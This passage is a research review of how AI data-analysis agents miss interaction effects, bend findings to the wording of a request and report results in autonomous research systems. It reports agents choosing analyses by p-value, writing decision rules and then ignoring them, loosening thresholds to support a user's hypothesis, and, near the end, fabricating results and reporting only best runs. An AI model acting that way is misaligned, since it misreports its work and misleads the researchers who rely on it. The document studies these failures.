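Each real effect in Liu's forecasting data came from a single predictor, so an agent could find it by checking the predictors one at a time. That approach can completely miss an interaction, an effect that appears only when two or more variables take certain values together.

Suppose an outcome is 10 points higher when exactly one of two unrelated features is above its median, and 10 points lower when both or neither are. Among rows where the first feature is high, the second is high half the time, so the gains and losses cancel. The same happens among rows where the first feature is low. Neither feature alone is related to the outcome, so collecting more data will not reveal a relationship. An agent that discards variables weakly correlated with the outcome before looking at combinations would discard both.

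Other interactions show only a weak effect when each variable is examined alone. *The Patterns That Agents Miss*, a test by the company Leap Labs, uses patient data with planted effects on a recovery score, including a two-way interaction worth 30 points and a three-way interaction worth −35 points in about a tenth of patients. If the three conditions are independent and equally common, each holds for about 46% of patients. Only about 22% of the patients who meet one condition also meet the other two, so a comparison on that condition alone would show a difference of about 7.5 points instead of 35. Leap Labs has a commercial interest in showing that agents miss things, because it sells private runs of its own discovery tool, which competes with general-purpose agents. However, the smaller difference follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on who runs the test.

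### Patterns planted in real tables

In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted patterns in 1,000-row tables from six public datasets on subjects such as traffic, house prices and bicycle hire. One program edited each table, so remembering the original dataset was not enough to answer the question. Another program checked that the planted pattern was detectable and, where the question needed a single answer, stronger than any competing pattern. Six models then analysed the tables in Python.

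The models correctly answered 83.8% of questions about data quality, such as which label stood for missing values, but only 41.9% of questions about how features affect the outcome.

| Model | Data quality | Feature effects | Feature effects, with precomputed statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5% | 51.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.5% | 45.3% | 75.0% |
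| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.9% | 34.4% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.2% | 29.7% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.6% | 18.8% | 53.1% |

The 41.9% combines nine types of feature question, only five of which concern pairs of features, so it is not a detection rate for interactions. The other four concern single features, such as one whose effect peaks in the middle of its range. Jia and colleagues do not report the two groups separately. One of the five pair types also requires only saying whether an effect is positive or negative, so a guess would be right half the time.

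The last column suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the search. In that condition, the models had the same tables and questions but could also consult summary statistics and a fitted model that estimates a curve for each feature and a surface for pairs of features. Accuracy on feature effects rose to 68.0%. Vague wording made the search harder. Without the precomputed statistics, accuracy was 51.0% when the question used statistical terms and 32.8% when it used business language, such as "Which pairs of features behave unexpectedly when considered together?"

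Every question about feature effects presupposed that a pattern existed, so the benchmark cannot measure how often these models would report an interaction in a table that had none.

### Finding the bad supplier and product

Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026), in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, set a problem whose answer is a set of combinations. In their simulated supply chain, some producers deliver low-quality batches of particular goods to a wholesaler, which supplies stores. The data don't show which batches are bad, so the agent has to trace where each store's goods came from, connect them with later drops in demand, and list the supplier-product pairs responsible.

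The researchers tested 15 configurations, each a model at a given level of reasoning effort, and ran each one five times under each of four conditions. They scored each list by the Jaccard index, which is the number of correct pairs on the list divided by the number of pairs on the list, in the true answer, or both. The average score over all 300 runs was 0.36. In the table, run-to-run variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, averaged over the four conditions.

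| Model and reasoning effort | Mean score | Run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 0.87 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | 0.65 | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 0.46 | 34% |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.37 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.34 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 0.10 | 200% |

Gemini's 200% is the highest value possible with five runs and occurs only when four of them score zero and one does not. So in each condition, Gemini at low effort failed completely in four runs and partly succeeded in one. More effort greatly helped GPT-5.4 and Gemini but not Claude Sonnet 4.6.

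Some configurations achieved perfect scores, so the data contained enough evidence to solve the problem. Łabędzki and colleagues conclude that most models do not reliably find a workable strategy, and that some repeated runs follow productive lines of reasoning while others do not. Redundant summary tables and a clearer prompt made almost no difference to the average score. A weaker signal in a different simulation reduced it from 0.41 to 0.23. Some low scores may reflect an earlier failure to trace the goods rather than an overlooked combination.

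The Jaccard index also does not distinguish missed causes from false ones. Suppose four pairs are responsible. An agent that lists only two of them misses half the causes and scores 2/4, or 0.5. An agent that lists all four plus four pairs that are not responsible scores 4/8, also 0.5, although half its list is wrong. All four conditions had quality problems, so the study did not measure how often agents blame a supplier when nothing is wrong.

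### One variable at a time

Checking single variables reveals little when an effect needs two causes, though it is a sensible way to start. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models a machine and four objects, and let them test any combination. Under one rule, any of the causal objects switched the machine on, while under the other, all of them had to be present.

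In the models' trials, two objects were causal. Under the "any" rule, testing each of the four objects alone is enough, because the two that work are the causes. Under the "all" rule, all four tests fail, which leaves 11 possible sets of two or more objects. GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 24 of 24 "any" trials and 22 of 24 "all" trials, a difference that could be chance. The drop was much larger for DeepSeek's reasoning model (from 24 to 8) and OpenAI's o4-mini (from 18 to 6). People also found the "all" rule harder: 34 of 51 succeeded, compared with 48 of 51 under the "any" rule.

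### Untested hypotheses and early stopping

Agents also leave many possibilities unexamined. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a budget to buy observations and experiments in a simulated system, then asked which variables directly affect an outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left an average of 4.6 variables unresolved when there were 6 variables and 8.5 when there were 18. Among the variables it resolved, it found a similar share of the true causes at both sizes (48% and 44%). When the researchers supplied a properly controlled experiment on every candidate, it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems, so its main weakness was in gathering evidence rather than interpreting it.

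A budget 125 times larger raised the share of completely correct answers from 17% to 78%. Untested variables caused 90% of the errors with the smaller budget and none with the larger one. Most of the remaining errors came from changing one variable without holding the others fixed. Some newer models do better. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without prompting and found exactly the right causes every time.

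These results concern effects that add up. The skill the benchmark rewards would not be enough to find an interaction. If an effect requires two causes together, adding one without the other changes nothing. An agent could therefore run a perfectly controlled experiment on each variable and conclude that neither matters.

An agent exploring without a question also has to think of a hypothesis before testing it. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave models databases of hospital records, wearable-sensor readings and company accounts, with no question and no limit on the number of steps. The researchers scored the models' findings against a checklist of facts that the data could support. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, covered 48% of the checklist on average. Some models stopped while their scores were still rising, and weaker ones looked at only a small part of the database.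 When the researchers turned each checklist item into an explicit question, the open-weight model Qwen3-Next did substantially better in most settings. It had missed many facts that it was able to find, because it had not looked for them.

A specific question can also narrow attention. *Selective attention in hypothesis-driven data analysis* found that students with a set hypothesis missed a glaring pattern in a dataset far more often than those who explored freely, according to *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025). Posit (2026), a maker of data-science software, tested whether agents would mention a subtle oddity in a plot they were asked to draw, such as a few points lying exactly on a line. The best two models scored only 16%. Posit attributes this mainly to the models' vision, since they reliably reported more obvious oddities. Models were also less likely to notice the oddity when they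 had added a fitted line to the plot.

### The arithmetic of searching for interactions

A systematic search would test every pair and triple of variables, including those the agent would not think to try. With 20 variables, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. A computer can usually fit that many simple regressions quickly, so computing time is rarely the obstacle.

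If no interactions exist, testing all 190 pairs at the 5% level produces 9.5 false positives on average, and testing all 1,140 triples produces 57. Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.00026 for pairs and 0.00004 for triples. An interaction that a single planned test would detect 80% of the time is then detected only about 20% of the time when testing all pairs and 10% when testing all triples.

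Interactions are also harder to measure precisely. An analyst estimates the effect of one yes-or-no variable by comparing two halves of the sample. A two-way interaction is the difference in that effect between two groups defined by a second variable, so estimating it splits the sample into quarters. With groups of equal size, the standard error doubles, and it doubles again for a three-way interaction.

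| Effect tested | Bonferroni threshold | Rows needed for 80% detection |
|---|---|---|
| One planned variable | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| Any of 190 pairs | 0.00026 | About 10,000 |
| Any of 1,140 triples | 0.00004 | About 50,000 |

The table assumes that all three effects are the same size and that a planned test of the first needs 1,000 rows. Most of the increase comes from the larger standard error, which multiplies the required sample by 4 for pairs and 16 for triples. The stricter threshold alone multiplies it by about 2.6 for pairs and 3.1 for triples.

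The number of tests grows further if the agent has to choose where to divide each numerical variable. With three possible cut-points per variable, each pair can be tested in nine ways, for a total of 1,710 tests. An agent with good reason to suspect an interaction between one pair of variables can avoid most of these tests, so testing only plausible hypotheses is often reasonable.

### False findings and missed interactions compared

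| | False finding | Missed interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | The agent tries several analyses and reports a favourable one, or misreads a result | The agent never tests the combination, or has too little data to detect it |
| What the report contains | A specific claim, often with a small p-value and an explanation | No mention of the combination, or a statement that each variable has no effect |
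| Data needed to measure the error | Data known to lack the effect | Data with a planted interaction of known size |
| What a user can notice | Many tests, an uncorrected p-value, or a result that fails on new data | Combinations missing from the code and log |
| Remedies that can worsen the other error | A stricter threshold, or fewer analyses | A looser threshold, or a wider search |

A missed interaction is harder for a user to catch than a false finding because the report contains no specific claim to check. A cautious report that finds no effects can also look like careful work.

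Testing for false interactions and testing for missed ones require different data. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compares statistical methods for finding interactions in language models' survey answers. On one type of data with no interactions, a published regression method with conventional standard errors reported a false interaction in every dataset. The paper measures detection separately, on data with planted interactions, where that fault could go unnoticed. It also finds that rounding answers to a four- or five-point scale can create small apparent interactions in data with none planted.

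Widening the search helps agents miss fewer real interactions but increases the risk of false ones. In experiments by He and colleagues, even ten rounds of search on a single outcome raised the false-positive rate. Tightening the standard has the opposite drawback. In return forecasting, agents told to apply a 5% standard missed more real predictors.

Repeating the analysis can lead to more false findings or more missed interactions, depending on how the user combines the runs. Suppose each run has a 40% chance of finding a real interaction and a 10% chance of reporting one particular false one, independently of the other runs. Over five runs, accepting anything that appears at least once finds the real interaction 92% of the time but also accepts the false one 41% of the time. Accepting only what appears in at least three runs lowers those rates to 32% and 1%. In practice the runs are not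 independent, so a majority rule would remove fewer false findings than this example suggests.

A low rate of false findings is no evidence that an agent rarely misses real effects. Suppose a table has 20 independent variables, and the only real effect is an interaction between two of them, neither of which matters on its own. An agent that tests each variable separately and applies Bonferroni's correction has at most a 5% chance of reporting a false effect, but it cannot find the interaction because it never tests pairs. Without the correction, the agent will report one false effect on average, with a 64% chance of at least one, and still miss the interaction.

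In a single answer to Jia and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna missed a real interaction and reported a false one. The data were a table of motorway traffic with a planted interaction between month and temperature. Luna compared several measures of interaction and chose month and weather description instead. That pair has 12 × 28 = 336 possible combinations for only 1,000 rows, or about three rows each. One of Luna's measures, uncorrected mutual information, tends to be too high when data are spread so thinly, which may explain the choice. The task was to name the strongest pair, so any wrong answer would replace the real interaction with a false one. An agent with a free choice can make the same substitution, as GPT-6-Luna did when it led with outcomes that the job-support programme had not affected.

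## How the wording of the request changes what agents report

An agent's report depends partly on how the user words the request. In Liu's return-forecasting experiment, adding a sentence about prior research to the request changed many verdicts, and asking for one compelling finding led GPT-6-Luna to report a significant result on almost every null dataset. Other researchers have varied the wording of requests to analyze real data, mostly from political science. These experiments measure susceptibility, meaning how much an agent's report changes when only the request changes. They cannot measure a false-positive rate because nobody knows the true effects in the data.

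An agent that reports an effect in data from a published null result could be right, because the original researchers might have missed a small one. But rewording the request adds no evidence about the effect. If a new wording raises the share of runs that support a hypothesis from 10% to 90%, most of the verdicts under that wording depend on the request.

### Asking for support

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, gave data from four political-science papers with null or near-null results to agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Their requests combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure for a significant result. They ran 640 sessions, or ten for each combination of agent, paper and request if the sessions were evenly divided.

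Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary requests and refused open requests to manipulate the analysis, calling them scientific misconduct. Some other wordings did not trigger refusals and produced inflated estimates. An agent's refusal of a blunt request is therefore weak evidence about how it will respond to a less obvious one.

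The inflation was larger where the research design left more choices open. The null experiments by He and colleagues fit this pattern, since searching added only a few percentage points to the false-positive rate when the outcome and population were fixed.

Bertran and colleagues scored verdicts instead of estimates. They wrote five versions of the request, called personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. The other two told the agent to look for support, one more forcefully. Four models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models) analysed three datasets under each persona. The datasets were the red-card data, a trial of how AI assistance affects the time programmers need, and a set of US election surveys about television news and political views.

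For the election surveys, the share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher under the most forceful persona than under the sceptical one. For the programming trial, it was 66 points higher. These gaps compare the two extremes, so switching from a neutral request to a forceful one would usually change the share less. Most of the difference came from telling the agent to look for support. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

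Claude Sonnet 4.5 also audited all 4,946 runs by reading their full transcripts. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs under the neutral, sceptical and optimistic personas, and 53% and 57% under the two personas told to look for support. The gap in support narrowed but did not disappear among the 3,303 runs that passed. Reading the transcripts probably helped, because they show the search for a favourable result, which is usually missing from the final script.

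### Similar estimates, different verdicts

The wording of a request can change an agent's conclusion while barely changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. Nate Breznau and colleagues had earlier given the same hypothesis and survey data to 73 teams of human researchers. Alizadeh's team ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each with a neutral request and 20 times each with a request to favour results that supported the hypothesis.

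| Agent | Request | Estimates that were negative and significant | Runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Seek support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Seek support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

A negative estimate means more immigration goes with less support for social policy. Eight of 72 human teams supported the hypothesis, a rate close to that of both agents under the neutral request.

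Under the neutral request, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, and about a fifth of these were negative and significant. A typical run therefore already contained about ten results that an agent could cite as support, so Claude Code could reach a new verdict without many new estimates. Scoring runs on all their estimates would have missed most of the change found by scoring them on their verdicts.

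Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule sets in advance what counts as support, for example at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. Claude Code wrote such a rule in 11 of its 20 plans under the neutral request and in 8 of 20 when asked to seek support.

The drop from 11 runs with a rule to 8 is too small to explain the rise from 2 supportive verdicts to 18. Under the neutral request, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. When the request was to seek support, at least 6 of the 8 did, because there were 18 supportive verdicts and only 12 runs without a rule. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2. Claude Code seems to have often written a rule and then not applied it. In a few runs it loosened the standard instead, and in one of these it counted a result with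 p = 0.10 as support.

The data of Bertran and colleagues show a similar gap between results and verdicts. On the election surveys, the p-values differed much less between personas than on the other two datasets, yet support for the hypothesis still differed by 34 points. Human researchers can also reach conclusions that don't closely follow their estimates. In the study by Breznau and colleagues, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

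Immigration might really reduce support for social policy, so Claude Code's 90% is not a false-positive rate. But a supportive verdict obtained with this request would be very weak evidence that it does.

### Stating a belief

Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether mentioning a belief, without asking for confirmation of it, changes the agents' findings. They told the agents to act as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and who favours tougher immigration laws. Both agents' average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 of 20 for Codex, which could easily be chance. Human teams with anti-immigration views had reported an average of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

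Miao and colleagues found a much larger effect in the same survey data. They gave Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a short paragraph expressing a pro- or anti-immigration view and told it to use its best statistical judgement. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The researchers ran 20 agents for each view and did the same for opposing views on three other questions: whether coffee is healthy, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass.

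On all four questions, the agents' findings tended to match the view they had been given. Pro-immigration agents tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, and anti-immigration agents that it reduces support. The average gap between their estimates was 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human researchers with opposing views. The gaps were similar with Codex running on GPT-5.4, and when the exact quantity to estimate was specified in advance.

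The agents started with nearly identical results, which diverged over the ten rounds. In one example, two agents found essentially the same negative association between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent accepted it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries explained it and decided to look at changes within each country over time. Either step is defensible, but each agent questioned a result only when it conflicted with its assigned view. The agents moved even further towards their assigned views when they chose which model to report.

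An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports. Three human experts read each report in a sample of 40, and 31 of those reports got a pass from at least two of the three. As in the minimum-wage study, passing review did not show that the agent had chosen its analysis without regard to the result.

Miao and colleagues also repeated the immigration experiment after randomly breaking the link between immigration and welfare attitudes. A gap of 0.008 remained between the two groups of agents, which cannot reflect a real effect of immigration. This is the closest their study comes to a test on null data, but the gap is still a measure of susceptibility, since it shows how far apart the two groups are and not how often an agent reports a significant effect.

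The gap was two and a half times as large on the real data as on the randomly reassigned data. One likely reason is that real countries differ in many ways related to both immigration and welfare attitudes, so changing the control variables can substantially change the estimate. Random reassignment removes most of those relationships, so agents' estimates can't differ as much.

The two studies' results may differ for several reasons. They used different models, and Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 specifications and report one. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, which would hide an agent's preference for one of them, although the verdicts in their study also changed little.

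### The same beliefs with newer models

Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration experiment on a corrected version of the data, using the original prompts with three models to separate the effect of the model from that of the design. The table counts only findings that were statistically significant and matched the agent's assigned view. The last column gives the average z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) for anti-immigration agents minus the average for pro-immigration agents.

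| Experiment | Anti-immigration agents | Pro-immigration agents | Difference in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, retest | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, retest | None | None | 0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna, retest | None | None | 0.2 |

The original paper's main text gives the difference as −5.7, but the retest reports −4.2, read from the original paper's supplementary figure. Both values are far larger in magnitude than the −0.6 among human researchers.

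The effect recurred with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it must have vanished with the newer models because of the models or the software that runs them, not the corrected data. A small effect might remain. If each group had 20 agents, as in the original design, finding no matches would still be compatible with a true rate of matching findings of up to about 14%.

The newer models still choose analyses partly by their p-values. GPT-6-Luna did so when it briefed a pro-immigration group, as its multiplier of 2.42 showed. It reported that immigration was associated with lower support for the unemployed, which was a poor fit for the group's position. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the request 20 times on the full data, the agent led with the same analysis 13 times, compared with 11 times in 20 when the request came from the anti-immigration side. Statistical significance affected which analysis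 the agent chose, and the user's political side made little difference.

An agent can choose a result partly for its p-value even when that result is ordinary among the possible analyses, so comparing it with the alternatives may not reveal the selection. Miao and colleagues propose an m-value, which measures how extreme a reported result is among the results that other reasonable analyses of the same data would give. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated it from 811 analyses that agents had considered under pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral requests. About 12% had a z-statistic at least as negative as the reported one. Doubling that share to allow for extreme results in either direction gives an m-value of 0.23, so the reported result was not unusually extreme.

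### Asking for the most significant result

The request was more explicit in the minimum-wage application. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents Card and Krueger's survey of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, taken before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. The agents had to compare the change in employment between the two states and report the most statistically compelling finding they could justify. They could choose how to measure employment, which restaurants to include and what to control for.

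GPT-6-Luna reported that the wage increase added 2.97 full-time-equivalent employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). Card and Krueger estimated 2.30 from a similar analysis. Replaying the agent on 3,000 subsamples gave a selection multiplier of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. The upper 95% bound on the corrected value was 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed the researchers' more cautious test. This failure does not show that the finding is false, because the multiplier measures how the agent chose the analysis and nobody knows the true effect of the wage increase.

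The multiplier understates how strongly individual choices depended on significance. GPT-6-Luna favoured an employment measure by a factor of 2 to 12.6 when that measure gave the most significant result, and it also tended to make whichever choice about adjusting for restaurant chain gave the more significant result. The multiplier is lower because the reported analysis used the agent's usual employment measure, a full-time-equivalent count that excludes managers. The agent chose this measure 39% of the time even when another would have given a more significant result. AI reviewers still judged nearly all the analyses sound.

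The agents had many chances to be influenced by results. In 97.9% of the replays, GPT-6-Luna ran some analysis before writing any script, and its reported p-values clustered just below 0.05.

Other models responded differently to the same request. The multiplier was 1.79 for GPT-6.1-Terra and 1.98 for GPT-6.1-Sol, but almost exactly 1 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which showed no measurable selection. On the full data, Claude wrote that it had looked at about 30 results and that leading with the smallest p-value would make the evidence seem stronger than it was.

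Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with a result at p ≤ 0.05 in 74% of the simulated null trials, so it is not generally immune. The wording might explain part of the difference. The minimum-wage request openly asked for statistical strength, while the request in the simulated trials asked for a compelling and defensible finding. Agents may be more likely to refuse an open request, as were the older agents that Asher and colleagues tested. But the simulated trials also offered many more outcomes and groups to choose from, so comparing the two experiments cannot isolate the effect of the wording.

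### Asking for criticism

Asking for harsh criticism to avoid false findings can lead a model to dismiss a real effect. Balani and Panda tested this with invented summaries of results, so they knew the correct interpretation. The model received a summary and did no analysis of its own, so it could change its interpretation but could not search for a better p-value. The researchers collected 30 responses for each combination of four summaries and four requests, and another language model judged whether each response's factual conclusion was wrong.

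| Result in the summary | Neutral | Asked for honesty | Asked to find significance | Asked for brutal criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| No effect, adequate sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No significant effect, sample too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |
| Apparent effect explained by another variable | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Asking the model to find significance did not make it report an effect when the summary showed none. Its tone was more positive in 90% of those responses, but its conclusions were still correct. When the sample was too small, most of its errors were reports of a credible null result, although the study could not distinguish no effect from an effect it had missed.

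Asking for brutal criticism led the model to cast doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 responses, for example by objecting to the sample size or to how similar the effects were across tasks. Similarly, in return forecasting, a stricter standard reduced false findings but made agents miss more real predictors.

The 97% is probably too high, because the judge also marked all 30 responses as having changed only in tone, a label that requires an essentially correct conclusion. The two labels contradict each other, so some of these responses may have criticised the study harshly without denying the effect. Each row also relies on a single summary, so it cannot show how the model would treat other real effects.

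### How long these findings last

The persona effect on immigration research that Miao and colleagues reported in July 2026 had disappeared in newer models by November, when the retest by Gunsilius and colleagues appeared. The retest cites Queen and Zou, who found that most findings about language models disappear or weaken within 15 months of publication. James Zou also co-wrote the original persona study.

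Model improvement alone does not explain the results of all four experiments with stated beliefs:

| Study | Models | Effect of a stated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Modest |
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Large |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Not detectable |
| Gunsilius and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Large |
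| Gunsilius and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6-Luna | Not detectable |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in the group that showed only a modest effect, even though it is older than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task probably matters too, because agents that must fit 100 models and report one have more chances to act on a belief than agents that estimate a single quantity in their own way. Two newer models resisted the user's belief in the retest, but they might still be influenced by one in other analyses.

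Requests to find support or a compelling result have had more lasting effects. They changed the verdicts of 2025 models and of Claude Opus 4.7, and in November 2026 GPT-6-Luna still chose its analyses partly by their p-values. The size of the effect varied greatly between models even within one experiment, as it did between Claude Code and Codex. A figure such as 18 of 20 therefore applies only to the model, request and dataset that produced it.

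A reassuring result, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5's multiplier of 1, also might not hold for the model's successor, or for Sonnet itself with a different request. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore argue for measuring selection in each new analysis instead of relying on what earlier studies found about a model. Repeating a test of stated beliefs is also cheap. Each analysis by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so running 20 agents for each of two opposing views would cost about $67.

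## Audits of findings reported by autonomous research systems

Several companies and university groups have built AI systems that choose a hypothesis, analyse data and write up the result. An audit rechecks claims that such a system has reported. Most of these claims concern real data, so the auditor does not know which effects exist.

### Kosmos and the random-gene comparison

Kosmos, which its developers introduced in November 2025, searches the literature, analyses data and proposes hypotheses. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, rechecked its claims about three public datasets on radiation:

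- A cell line's capacity to respond to DNA damage, measured before irradiation, predicts how strongly radiation activates genes controlled by p53, a protein that suppresses tumours.
- In breast cancer cells, the prior activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, predicts how strongly radiation turns other groups of genes down or up.
- The average activity of 12 genes predicts how soon prostate cancer shows signs of returning after radiotherapy and hormone treatment.

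The expression levels of many genes rise and fall together, so even a gene picked at random may correlate with the outcome. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore compared Kosmos's genes with random genes from the same dataset, citing an earlier paper titled *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. For the prostate claim, they drew 5,000 random sets of 12 genes and ran the same analysis on each. The p-value is the share of random sets that did at least as well as Kosmos's set.

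| Claim | Sample | Result | Random genes or sets that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA damage response predicts p53 response | 4 cell lines | Rank correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| OGT predicts how far genes are turned down | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| CDO1 predicts how far genes are turned up | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
| 12 genes predict recurrence (ranking of patients) | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.66% |
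| 12 genes predict recurrence (size of effect) | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

Nusrat and Nusrat count one well-supported discovery (CDO1), one uncertain result (the 12 genes) and one false result (the p53 claim). They leave out OGT, which also failed. With OGT included, two of Kosmos's four claims had no support.

Four cell lines are too few to support or refute the p53 claim, so "false" is too strong a word for it. They can be ranked in 24 orders, and 18 of those (75%) give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.40. Even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance one time in 12. Kosmos's error was to present the claim as a discovery.

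The test of CDO1 is too lenient because it doesn't account for how many genes Kosmos considered. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes did at least as well as CDO1. Kosmos had already analysed the data that the auditors used to test CDO1, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be for a gene named in advance. A search through 180 unrelated genes would find a correlation this strong about half the time. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that independent data would be better.

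They also acknowledge that the method treats genes as interchangeable. Some genes are barely active in a given type of cell, so their readings are mostly noise and correlate with little else. If the comparison includes many of them, an ordinary active gene can look exceptional.

The two results for the 12 genes conflict, probably because one of the comparisons is flawed. A concordance of 0.613 means that in about 61% of comparable pairs of patients, the one with the higher score had the earlier recurrence, against 50% for guessing. The hazard ratio measures how much the recurrence rate increases with each one-unit rise in the score, so a gene set whose score hardly varies between patients can have a large hazard ratio and still predict poorly. Nusrat and Nusrat do not describe putting the scores on a common scale, so the concordance is the better evidence, although it comes from the same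 patients whose data Kosmos had analysed.

### A spike at t = 2 in 651 papers

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) produces economics papers without human guidance. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes how Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, proposes ideas, fetches public data, writes the analysis and drafts the paper. Other models review the drafts and compare the papers with published research.

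In March 2026, the economist Scott Cunningham collected all 651 papers then available. His main aim was to learn how agents think researchers present such findings, according to the introduction quoted in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*. He also looked for signs of p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

The usual sign of p-hacking is a surplus of results just past the significance threshold, which is about 1.96 in large samples for a t-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error). Cunningham calculated t-statistics from the coefficients and standard errors printed in the papers and found a spike at t = 2. He reported this as evidence of p-hacking on 27 March, then retracted the claim on 30 March after a reader's question led him to the real cause of the spike. Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a collection of summaries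 of his posts, records both.

The cause was rounding. Suppose a table gives a coefficient of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01. Their ratio is 2, but the unrounded coefficient could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025 and the unrounded standard error from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true t-statistic could be anywhere from 1 to 5. When outcomes are measured on a small scale, such as a proportion, many table entries have only one or two significant digits, and their ratios cluster at whole numbers.

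When Cunningham dropped the results that were exactly 2, his measure of bunching fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where 1 would mean no bunching. This correction also discards any manipulated results that rounded to 2, so rerunning the agents' code to recover the unrounded values would be a better test.

Rounding also misled researchers studying human economists. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) found signs of p-hacking in published economics, particularly in two types of study. One was difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between groups and which APE's agents use heavily. A later comment on their work, also called *Methods Matter*, adjusted for rounding, and the evidence of p-hacking at the 5% threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences studies.

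The lack of a surplus does not rule out p-hacking in the APE papers. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, simulated two sets of studies in which p-hacking had raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%. Only one set showed bunching, a surplus of p-values just below 0.05. Bunching appears when p-values change only slightly from one analysis to the next, as when an analyst adds control variables one at a time and stops soon after crossing 0.05. When an agent switches to an unrelated outcome and there is no effect, a significant p-value is as likely to be near 0.01 as near 0.05.

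### Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2

Two other systems write machine-learning papers: AI Scientist v2, built by Sakana AI, and Agent Laboratory, developed by the chip company AMD with academic collaborators (Undark, 2026). *Science* covered an investigation of both in May 2026. The computer scientist Nihar Shah said the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly, and ran experiments several times but reported only the best outcome (NDTV, *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*).

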